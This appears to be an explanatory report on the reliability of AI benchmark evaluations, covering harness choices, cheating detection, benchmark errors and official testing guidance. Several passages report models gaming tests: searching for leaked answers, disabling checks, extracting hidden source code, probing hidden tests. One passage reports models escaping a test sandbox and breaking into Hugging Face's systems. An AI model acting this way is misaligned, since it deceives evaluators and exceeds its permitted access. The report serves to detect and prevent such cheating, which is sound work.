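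The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model decides which notes to carry forward as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed for long tasks. For Astra, it keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and running costs:

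| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

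The two headline scores come from different levels of reasoning effort. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the gap between the scores is 35.9 points. Astra scored higher and cost less to run in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

OpenAI had already found a likely reason while investigating the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out the game again on each turn and gradually lost access to its earlier moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to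 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output as before. OpenAI had an obvious interest in blaming the harness, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support that explanation too.

The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies because they all get the same interface, although that interface suits some models better than others. A model trained to rely on retained reasoning loses more without it than a model that writes good notes. The Provider Adapter score is more useful to a buyer whose product will have the same features. It is also more useful to a safety evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do, because a capable attacker would use the best available setup.

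Comparing one model's Provider Adapter score with another's Standard score makes no sense, but many people did it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% mixed the two harnesses, and that TNW had published it too. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

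### Two ways to cheat

In late 2025, the US government's CAISI used an AI tool to search its old test transcripts for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, who describe the results, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers built it, in a way that undermines the measurement. The definition doesn't depend on the model's intent.

The analysis covers two kinds of cheating. In *solution contamination*, the model finds information that gives away the answer, such as a published walkthrough. In *grader gaming*, it exploits the way the task is scored. The percentages below are the share of all transcripts in which cheating led to a successful result. They are lower bounds, since the tool used to detect cheating may have missed some cases.

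| Benchmark | What the models did | Kind | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Searched the internet for answers and walkthroughs | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up or installed newer versions of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks so that the tests would pass | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Crashed the server without exploiting the specified flaw | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

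Most of these rates are too low to matter on average, but they can still distort a comparison. All four Cybench cases NIST reports came from two of the eleven models tested: three from GPT-5 and one from o3. If GPT-5 had tried each of the 40 tasks three times, its three cheats would have added 2.5 points to its score and nothing to most of the other models' scores. These models are also old, so the rates are a poor guide to how often current ones cheat.

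The CVE-Bench figure is partly the testers' fault. Each task describes a known software flaw and asks the model to cause specified damage to a server, such as making it unavailable. CAISI's instructions hadn't said that the model must use that flaw, so a model that overwhelmed the server with requests found an unwanted solution without breaking a stated rule.

### Closing the loopholes

The simplest way to stop a model from looking up answers is to disconnect it from the internet. But that can prevent legitimate work, because programmers and security researchers go online to read documentation and install software. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the agency now runs coding tests fully offline, but allows software installation and access to a short list of approved websites in cyber tests.

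Some test environments contain the answers. A software project's change history may include the repair that the model is supposed to write, so testers should delete that history. They should also stop the model from editing the files that determine its score. Hidden tests help catch programs that work only for the examples the model was given.

CAISI also rewrote the CVE-Bench prompt. The old prompt forbade models to look up any more details about the flaw. This was too strict, since a human researcher would normally download the affected program and study it. The new prompt allows this but forbids looking for detailed analyses of the flaw or ready-made attack code. It also warns that causing the damage without exploiting the flaw will count as a failure. Clear rules make the test fairer, because when instructions are ambiguous, the score partly measures how each model interprets them.

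A model may disobey a rule in its prompt. Angulo and colleagues don't count such rules as controls, because a test's integrity can't depend on the good behaviour of the system being tested. Technical barriers are better but can also fail. In July 2026, models in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Testers of very capable models therefore need to monitor network traffic from outside the environment, since a model that escapes might also be able to alter the record of what it did.

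### Reading the transcripts

Evaluators should start by reading the transcripts of a small trial run, when mistakes are still easy to fix. The International Network recommends alternating between small and larger trials until everything works, and keeping both the model's transcripts and those of any language-model judge. Evaluators should label each transcript with the model version, the settings and the exact version of the test code, so that nobody mistakes a trial for the final run.

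Transcripts reveal scores that are too low as well as too high. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, collect cases in which a missing tool, conflicting instructions or a scoring fault lowered a model's score. One scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, led testers to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. Transcripts also show failed attempts to cheat, which a pass-or-fail result doesn't record. For example, OpenAI's o3 once searched for a leaked solution and didn't find it.

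Kirgis and colleagues also studied the airline tasks in τ-bench, using a strict measure: the share of tasks that a model solves in all five attempts. Errors and ambiguities in the tasks had caused performance on this measure to be underestimated by nearly 50%. Testers who looked only at the scores would probably have blamed the models.

Reading every transcript by hand takes too long, so CAISI has several language models review them first. It started with reviewers that flagged too much, which might include every internet search, and had people check the flagged cases. The reviewers became more accurate once CAISI gave them the intended solution and examples of what did and didn't count as cheating. When their verdicts differed, the cause was often an unclear rule that CAISI could fix.

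People still need to check the flagged transcripts, because most flags can be false even if the automated reviewer is fairly accurate. Suppose models cheat in 10 of 1,000 transcripts, and the reviewer catches 90% of the cheats but flags 2% of the honest runs. It will flag 9 cheats and about 20 honest runs, so a person has to read about 29 transcripts instead of 1,000. Reading only those would miss the remaining cheat, so testers should also read a random sample of unflagged transcripts.

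It is unclear how well automatic reviewers work on long transcripts. According to *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), much of what people know about these methods comes from informal experiments. The paper's open questions include how much accuracy falls as transcripts get longer, and whether a reviewer does better when it looks for one behaviour at a time.

### How to count a cheat

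If the firm's model checks 100 invoices, it might get 60 right without cheating, get 20 wrong, and open a file containing the answers for the other 20. The model's score will be 60% if the firm counts those 20 as failures, 75% if it leaves them out, and 80% if it counts them as successes.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, had the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the task length, in hours of work for a skilled person, at which the model succeeds half the time. On METR's usual harness, Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model METR had tested. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it designed its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

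| How to count cheating | Invoice example | Sol's time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 60% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 75% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | 80% | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. A time horizon is more sensitive to such choices than an ordinary score because it depends heavily on the longest tasks a model can complete, and the test has few of those. When METR left out the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval was 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

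All three methods can mislead. Counting cheating as failure, METR's standard rule, underestimates a model that could have done the task honestly but took a shortcut. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving those attempts out assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest, but it may well have cheated mainly on the tasks it couldn't solve.

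METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measure of Sol's capabilities. It relied instead on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but cautions readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

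The best solution is to close the loophole and run the affected tasks again. If the firm deletes the answer file and the model then gets 8 of the 20 invoices right, its score is 68%. When a rerun is impossible, testers can report the range from 60% to 80%. CAISI advises discarding the affected runs when violations are rare and building a penalty into the scoring when they are common. A buyer who needs honest work has good reason to count cheating as failure in any case. Testers should choose their rule before they see the results, so that they can't pick whichever number suits them.

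### The same task five times

An agent that solves 80% of tasks might solve the same 80% every time, or it might have an 80% chance of solving each task on each attempt. Over five attempts, the first agent will solve 80% of the tasks every time, but the second will solve only about 33% of them every time (0.8⁵). Both get the same average score, but the first is much more useful to the accountancy firm, which could learn which invoices the agent can't handle and give those to a bookkeeper. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes this argument and asks NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement instead of an optional setting.

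In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. To measure consistency, they calculated (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded, and averaged the results. A task that an agent always solves or always fails scores 1. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and three score 0.04.

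Consistency was low for all the models, even though the researchers set the temperature to zero wherever they could to minimize randomness in the models' choice of words. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they can approach a task in more ways. Five runs give only a crude measure of consistency on any single task. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of success has a true consistency of zero but will score 0.2 on average.

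The researchers also reworded the instructions and made tools fail at random. Most models handled the tool failures well, but some did noticeably worse with the reworded instructions. Overall reliability, which combines consistency, robustness to such changes, and how well agents predict their own success, improved only slightly over 24 months of new models. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost zero on GAIA.

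Two benchmarks with one harness each are limited evidence for a claim about agents in general, and another harness could produce different results. The τ-bench test also used only 26 of the original 50 tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. But a firm can repeat the experiment on its own work with fairly few runs. Running 40 invoices five times takes as many runs as testing 200 invoices once. Testing 200 gives a better estimate of average accuracy, while repeating 40 shows whether the failures are predictable.

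### Reporting the conditions of each run

A benchmark's builders can check once whether its items have leaked into public data, but they can't promise that no model will find the answers during a test. That depends on whether the harness allowed internet access and how the model used it. The same model may solve a task itself in one run and find a walkthrough in another. Angulo and colleagues conclude that whoever publishes a score has to report on the run that produced it.

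Their disclosure form has four fields. The table shows a shortened version of their example, a test of whether a model can find the gene behind a patient's disease.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Results by group | Four groups of cases, each with its size and a score with an interval |
| Elicitation budget | Exact version of the harness; one attempt; temperature zero; no searching |
| Contamination controls | One entry for each of the five types of leak |
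| Regeneration | Items published, but no procedure for making new ones |

In the third field, testers mark each type of leak "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable". In the example, the testers control direct leaks by not publishing the scored items with their answers. They admit that the case reports behind the items are public, and they enter "unknown" for later discoveries because they can't verify when each model's training data ended. For answers found during the run, they enter "controlled" because the network was off and someone reviewed the transcripts. But nobody monitored the boundary of the test environment, so under the form's rules the answer should be "unknown".

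In the audit that found no document covering all five types of leak, Angulo and colleagues also had their two outside readers check the other fields. After exclusions, 38 of the 41 documents remained. Of these, 13% fully reported the elicitation budget, 39% included results by group and 11% covered regeneration. None of the 12 system cards, which companies publish with their own models, fully reported an elicitation budget, compared with 4 of the 19 benchmark papers.

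These percentages are uncertain because the two readers often disagreed. Their agreement ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 depending on the field, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The lowest values are partly an effect of the statistic, which can fall to zero when nearly every document gets the same rating. But on elicitation budgets, the readers gave the same rating to only 48% of the 29 documents used to measure agreement. They mostly disagreed about how much detail a document must give about its harness, and one of the paper's authors settled the disputes. The 13% depends on a strict standard, since 92% of the documents mentioned elicitation in some way.

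The form is easy to complete and makes omissions obvious, but outsiders can't verify the answers. It also has no field for grader gaming, so a run in which the model disabled the failing tests could still be reported as clean on all five types of leak. Testers should add how they looked for cheating, how many cases they found and how they counted them.

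## Finding errors in a benchmark and deciding when to retire it

A carefully run test still gives a misleading score if the grader rejects correct answers. In 2026, audits of three leading benchmarks found far more errors than most users had expected. An audit usually has four steps:

1. Pick the items that strong models keep failing, since some of those failures may be the item's fault.
2. Have several experts work through each item before they see the official answer.
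3. Check whether the grader accepts correct solutions that differ from the official one.
4. Correct or remove the broken items, then rescore the models.

Checking only the items that models fail is a good way to find graders that are too strict, but it misses most of the lenient ones, because an item that accepts wrong answers looks like one that models can solve. Auditors therefore need to check some passes too. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes go into a software project, reviewed fixes that the SWE-bench grader had passed. They would have rejected many of them. The four maintainers cover only 95 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, and a maintainer may reject working code because it is badly written.

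How to rescore a benchmark depends on the type of error. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes two faulty maths problems found in January 2026. One had a grading error, so Epoch regraded its stored answers. The other had a mistake in the question, which made the old answers useless, so Epoch reran that problem on every model that had scored over 10%. The benchmark has 48 scored problems, so one faulty problem can change a model's score by about 2 percentage points.

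### SWE-bench Verified

Three experts reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified before its 2024 release. By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether limits in the models or flaws in the tests caused the slowdown.

The audit covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. At least 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test, for example, looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task didn't mention, and the remaining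 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited problems, all of which a strong model often failed. That is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark, and it is a minimum because nobody audited the other 362. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", this is well above the 5–10% error rate that Epoch had previously estimated. A model that scores 80.9% fails about 95 problems, so flawed tests could account for most of its failures.

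GPT-5.2 passed the flawed tests on 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve. One task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it had memorized roughly which version of the software introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models from different companies for memorized details. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, reproduced details of both the problem and the official fix. These examples are good evidence of contamination, but they don't show how many of the 500 problems it affected.

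### How a model scored 80% on a test that was 30% broken

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. In July 2026 it withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, with a researcher making the final decision, and this review found 200 broken tasks. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken.

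A "broken" task can have any of four faults: tests that are too strict, prompts that leave out requirements, prompts that mislead, or tests that check too little. Tests that check too little make a task easier to pass, so they don't lower the maximum score. This partly explains how the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks rejected every correct solution, a model that didn't cheat could score at most 70%.

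| | Agents and researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Maximum score if all of them reject correct work | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Broken tasks whose main fault is a lenient test | About 30 | About 69 |
| Maximum score if only the other broken tasks reject correct work | 76.7% | 75.4% |

Both adjusted maximums are still below 80.3%, or 587 solved tasks, so the model must have passed at least 26 of the tasks with other faults by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers' count. A strict test rejects many correct solutions but not all of them, and a model might guess the expected function name from the surrounding code, remember the original fix, or look it up during the evaluation.

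Some evidence suggests that models looked up fixes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. In a study by the coding-tool company Cursor, relayed by the software vendor Hyrax (2026), Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% once it could no longer read those histories or browse the web freely. The lower score is just under both adjusted maximums, as one would expect if the audit is about right, but this is a second-hand account of one company's experiment.

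A score of 80.3% means that the model passed some tasks the auditors considered broken, but this neither refutes the audit nor proves that the model cheated. Developers could make such scores much easier to interpret by reporting results on the sound and broken tasks separately.

The 30% could also be too low, since reviewers examined only tasks the filter had flagged. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks in which lenient tests were the most common problem. One task was to let people register without an email address, but both of its tests supplied one. Another task's tests required an incorrect result, so a correct program would fail. The author relied on Claude for at least some of the analysis, so the individual verdicts need checking.

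### FrontierMath's 42%

For a long time, Epoch AI underestimated FrontierMath's error rate. Epoch's *The Benchmark* reports that a second review of a random sample found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. In May 2026, Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says that after human review, Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total. The gap suggests that an ordinary second review by experts misses many errors. OpenAI also says that stronger models now make flaws easier to find.

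The corrections raised all the scores but left the rankings similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). So here too, the rankings were more reliable than the scores.

The errors also affected forecasts. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* combined 127 runs of various models on the three easier tiers and found that 57% of the problems had been solved at least once. Epoch guessed that more attempts would never get those models past 70%, and assumed that at most 10% of the problems had errors. The later review corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in these tiers, or 43%, which is also the share that no run had solved. The two groups can't be exactly the same, since a model can sometimes solve a problem despite a small error, but some problems probably seemed too hard only because they had errors.

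### When the best models all score near 100%

AI models nearly solved Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest set, within 14 months of its launch. The best score at launch in July 2025 was about 5%. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). On the corrected set, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% in June 2026 and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports as 98%.

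Part of this rise came from the corrections. Epoch corrected or removed 19 of the 50 original problems. If all 19 had been unsolvable as graded, no model could have scored above 62% on the original version without cheating. To tell how much of the rise came from better models and how much from the corrections, testers would have to compare the same model's scores on both versions.

The corrected Tier 4 has 41 private problems, and the models' scores mean that Astra solved 40 and Fable 5 solved 36. Even if Astra solved everything that Fable 5 did plus four more, chance alone would produce a gap this one-sided between two equally good models one time in eight. Tier 4 was therefore already a weak way to compare the best models in June, when the top score was still 88%.

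*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) studied saturation in 60 text benchmarks, using an index that accounts for uncertainty in leaderboard scores. A benchmark's age and scale strongly predicted saturation, while keeping the test set private made little difference. Tier 4 fits this pattern, since only two of its problems were public. Models can still get better at mathematics even if a private test set keeps them from memorising the answers.

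### The argument of *The Benchmark Ceiling*

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, treat a benchmark as something that wears out. In their model, an item's power to separate the best AI systems is

φ(θ − *c*) × (1 − *z*)

where θ is the item's difficulty, *c* is the ability of the best systems, and *z* is how exposed the item is, from 0 for a secret item to 1 for one that developers can fully prepare for. The function φ is highest when difficulty and ability match. A benchmark's validity is the weighted sum over its items, and the lower it is, the noisier the scores are.

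The paper doesn't specify φ, but one natural choice is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success. This comes from the simple statistical model described earlier, in which success depends on ability minus difficulty. An item that the best systems solve half the time then provides 0.25 units of information, and one that they solve 98% of the time provides about 0.02, so it would take about 13 of the easier items to replace the harder one. If the harder item is also half exposed, its value falls to 0.125.

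As AI systems improve, builders need harder items. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing them rises faster and faster because few experts can do it. They also argue that private builders spend too little on new items because others get most of the benefit. They want builders to keep current items secret but publish how they choose experts, check for contamination and retire items.

The argument is plausible, but the paper's data support only one part of it. The data cover more than 1,000 people and come from micro1, a company that hires professionals for AI training and evaluation. The premium over workers' usual pay was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. This suggests that the necessary expertise is scarce, but it doesn't measure how quickly any benchmark loses information. Esposito and Zhang list how item difficulty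 changes over time as an open question.

Other evidence is mixed. The finding that older benchmarks are more often saturated supports the part about age. The finding that private test sets make little difference suggests that saturation depends less on exposure than on improving ability, although an exposed benchmark can still give inflated scores. AI may also make new tests cheaper to build. In *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Epoch AI's Greg Burnham and Tom Adamczewski discuss this possibility and explain why they find saturation less alarming than it looks.

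### Whether to repair, replace or keep a benchmark

Before relying on a benchmark, a team should at least look for these signs:

| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| The grader rejects correct solutions or accepts wrong ones | Repair the items and rescore |
| Models recite answers, or do much worse on similar new items | Replace the exposed items |
| The best models' scores differ by no more than chance would explain | Replace the benchmark for comparing those models, but keep it for weaker ones |
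| Known errors could explain most of the best model's failures | Don't treat small gains as progress until after repairs |
| None of the above | Keep the benchmark and set a date for the next check |

The team should check a random sample of items as well as the ones that models fail. Even if experts find no errors in 50 random items, the true error rate could still be about 6%.

A benchmark can do well on one of these checks and badly on another. Stanford AIMS's *SWE-bench Verified* marks the benchmark of that name as not saturated, based on the results of 134 AI systems on all 500 problems. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's decision to stop using the benchmark, because a test can separate weak systems from strong ones and still have too many errors to measure small gains among the strongest.

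Builders should avoid adding new tasks to a benchmark while repairing it, because it would then be hard to tell whether the repairs or the new tasks changed the scores. In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, Gabor recommends audits by AI and small version updates that only fix errors.

Replacing a saturated benchmark with a slightly harder one of the same kind may not help for long. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) suggests giving up at least one of four familiar features: text-only tasks, short tasks, easy grading, and tasks that human experts do better than AI. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 open Erdős problems. Astra, one of the five AIs they tested, solved two problems (3%), which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

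### Auditors with a stake in the result

OpenAI's models compete on both of the coding benchmarks it audited. Such a developer may look hardest for errors that lower its own models' scores, and it could lose interest in a benchmark just when a rival takes the lead. OpenAI chose which SWE-bench Verified problems to audit by looking at where its o3 model failed. That is a sensible way to find tests that are too strict, but correcting only those problems would tend to help o3 and models with similar weaknesses.

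Still, developers have thousands of test runs to examine and can afford to pay engineers. OpenAI also withdrew its recommendation and published evidence that its own model had seen test answers, which makes a purely self-serving explanation less likely. Epoch doesn't sell competing models, although OpenAI funded FrontierMath.

Independent auditors can choose different items and look for errors that a developer has little reason to report, such as tests that pass bad work. They can also be quicker. The LessWrong post appeared the day after OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, about five months before OpenAI retracted the advice. But auditors can't make anyone act on what they find. A commenter on that post had audited the entire benchmark and estimated that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable, but got no reply after reporting the problem to its maintainers.

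## How research findings enter official testing guidance

Nobody has to test differently when researchers find a flaw in a benchmark. Official guidance is usually voluntary too, but it reaches people who don't read research papers, and a buyer can ask a testing company whether it followed the guidance. The main chain of documents on benchmark testing began in the United States in late 2025 and reached an international network of government bodies by July 2026.

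### CAISI and the International Network

CAISI is the part of NIST that tests advanced AI models and writes guidance on testing them. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. An executive order now directs agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

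The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Like CAISI, it has dropped "safety" from its name, which was previously the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | The US institute founds the Network |
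| Late 2025 | CAISI publishes its open questions in measurement science and its study of cheating |
| December 2025 | Network members meet industry representatives in San Diego |
| 30 January 2026 | CAISI releases its draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2 |
| 13 February 2026 | The Network publishes its points of agreement and open questions |
| 31 March 2026 | Comments on the draft close |
| July 2026 | The Network publishes its best-practice document |

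Keller and colleagues noted in their list of open questions that few guidelines existed for building reliable benchmarks. They also asked what evaluators should report, how they should express uncertainty, and which human baselines to use. CAISI then hosted the San Diego meeting, alongside the AI conference NeurIPS, to look for practices that governments and companies could agree on.

CAISI strongly influenced what the Network agreed. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the preliminary consensus as reflecting many of CAISI's efforts, including the draft CAISI had released two weeks earlier. Because the Network then built its July document on that draft, the two documents' agreement on many points is weak evidence that the advice is right.

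### The draft's three stages

CAISI wrote the draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, test or use AI. The draft presents its practices in the order a tester would use them.

The first stage is to define the objective and choose benchmarks that meet it. A general mathematics test would be a poor choice for an accountancy firm that wants to know how often a model misses a mismatch on an invoice. For high-stakes uses, the draft lists measuring a system's best or worst behaviour as an emerging practice.

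Next, the tester designs the protocol, runs the test, tracks the results and fixes bugs. The protocol should allow fair comparisons, resemble real use, control costs and, if the objective requires it, get the best performance out of the model.

The last stage covers analysis and reporting. Testers should account for uncertainty from variation between runs and from the choice of items, and their claims should be no broader than the evidence. The draft also encourages them to share item-level results and, as an emerging practice, transcripts.

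NIST has apparently not published a final version. The Network's July document still cites the initial draft, and CAISSI has since moved on to other subjects. On 24 November it released another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments open until 22 February. Uplift is the extra ability that people gain from using an AI system.

### What the Network took from research

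The Network's advice on defining a construct closely matches the recommendations that Bean and colleagues published in November 2025.

| Bean and colleagues recommend | The Network advises |
|---|---|
| Define the construct | Give a "precise and operational definition", state its scope and admit what it leaves out |
| Measure only that construct | Measure sub-components separately, or in a way that doesn't confound the result |
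| Justify the benchmark's validity | Explain the choice of tasks and metrics, compare the benchmark with similar ones and discuss its limitations |

The Network almost certainly drew on Bean and colleagues' work for its advice on validity, either directly or through NIST's draft. Two groups could give such sensible advice independently, but the wording suggests a connection. The Network generally calls the thing being measured a "measurement construct", but in this advice it switches to "phenomenon", the word that Bean and colleagues use. It also lists their paper in its bibliography, though it doesn't cite it next to this advice.

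Some of this advice doesn't fit its new readers. Bean and colleagues wrote for people who build benchmarks and can explain why they chose each task, whereas the Network's guidance is for evaluators who mostly use existing benchmarks, and it explicitly doesn't cover building new ones. An evaluator who downloads a public benchmark can only check whether its builders justified their choices, and many didn't.

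The influence of the cheating study by CAISI's Hamin and Edelman is easier to trace, because the Network links to it directly. The study drew on CAISI's old transcripts. Within about eight months, the ten-member Network had repeated the study's warnings about leaked answers and disabled checks, and had recommended similar safeguards, including using language models to search transcripts for cheating.

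Government researchers help move findings into guidance because they also write some of the papers. Two of Bean's co-authors, Cozmin Ududec and Lennart Luettgau, work at the UK's AI Security Institute. Ududec is also an author of at least seven of the 27 works in the Network's bibliography. The Network also cites a paper on reading transcripts that Hamin, who co-wrote the cheating study, worked on with UK researchers. These contacts make it easier for good research to reach the people writing guidance, but findings by researchers without them may take longer.

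### A request to measure reliability

In their comment on the draft, researchers at Princeton University asked NIST to make reliability a separate evaluation objective alongside capability. They drew on tests of 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, which also produced Rabanser and colleagues' findings on agents that succeed in one run and fail in the next. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework already treats "valid and reliable" as the foundation of trustworthy AI, so the researchers were partly asking NIST to apply its own principle.

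They count consistency, robustness, the ability to predict failure and safety as parts of reliability, where safety means how much harm an agent's failures do. Accuracy scores do not reflect that harm. An agent that formats one payment incorrectly and an agent that pays £50,000 to the wrong supplier have each failed one task.

The Princeton researchers also want testers to say whether a score is high enough for an agent to work unsupervised. An agent that gets 90% of invoices right could be useful to a bookkeeper who checks its work, but it would leave errors in about 100 of every 1,000 invoices if nobody checked them.

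Faulty benchmarks can make reliability especially hard to measure. Suppose an agent is 95% sure of an answer and is right, but the answer key is wrong. The agent loses a point for accuracy and also looks overconfident. When researchers used a checked subset of τ-bench, nearly all agents appeared better at predicting their own success.

The main objection to repeated runs is that they leave less money for new test items. The case for repeated runs is strongest for agents that can spend money or delete files, and the Princeton researchers also emphasize agents most.

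The Princeton researchers' request has had little visible effect so far. NIST has not issued a revised draft, so there is none in which it could have adopted the change. The Network refers readers to Rabanser and colleagues for agent tests, but it advises evaluators to balance the number of repeated runs against their budget. This is close to the approach in NIST's draft that the researchers had asked NIST to change.

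### A request to test for discrimination

The National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other civil-rights and civil-society groups sent NIST a letter, *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). They were mainly concerned that a well-run test can still miss the most important harms if nobody decides to measure them.

NFHA had tried out the draft by testing whether several language models showed racial bias when recommending homes. It scored the answers automatically, but people who checked the raw data found invented facts and broken prompts that the automatic scoring had missed. NFHA also warns that a company may withdraw the model used as a judge, which would break the test. Testers who want to monitor a product for years therefore need a plan for replacing the judge.

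The groups want evaluators to look for two kinds of discrimination in areas such as housing, lending, employment and criminal justice. *Disparate treatment* means giving people different answers because they belong to different protected groups. A tester could send the same home-buying request twice, changing only a detail that suggests the buyer's race, and compare the neighbourhoods the model recommends. *Disparate impact* means a seemingly neutral rule has worse results for one group. A model that recommends only homes near the buyer's current address could keep people in segregated areas without considering race.

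They also want results for each protected group, because an average can hide a large difference between groups. If one group makes up 80% of buyers, and a model gives good recommendations to 94% of that group and 74% of everyone else, its overall score is 90%.

The groups also ask for stricter standards in high-stakes areas, monitoring after release, human review, and advice on what to do when a test finds harm. They want NIST to help pay for benchmarks in these areas and to tell technical staff to involve lawyers and compliance teams.

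Some of these requests ask too much of a voluntary document on testing methods, which can't make monitoring mandatory. But the draft already covers worst-case behaviour, and NIST could easily add discrimination as an example. CAISI's own list of open questions had already included two of the same gaps. In it, Keller and colleagues wrote that evaluators often neglect what happens after deployment and rarely involve the public.

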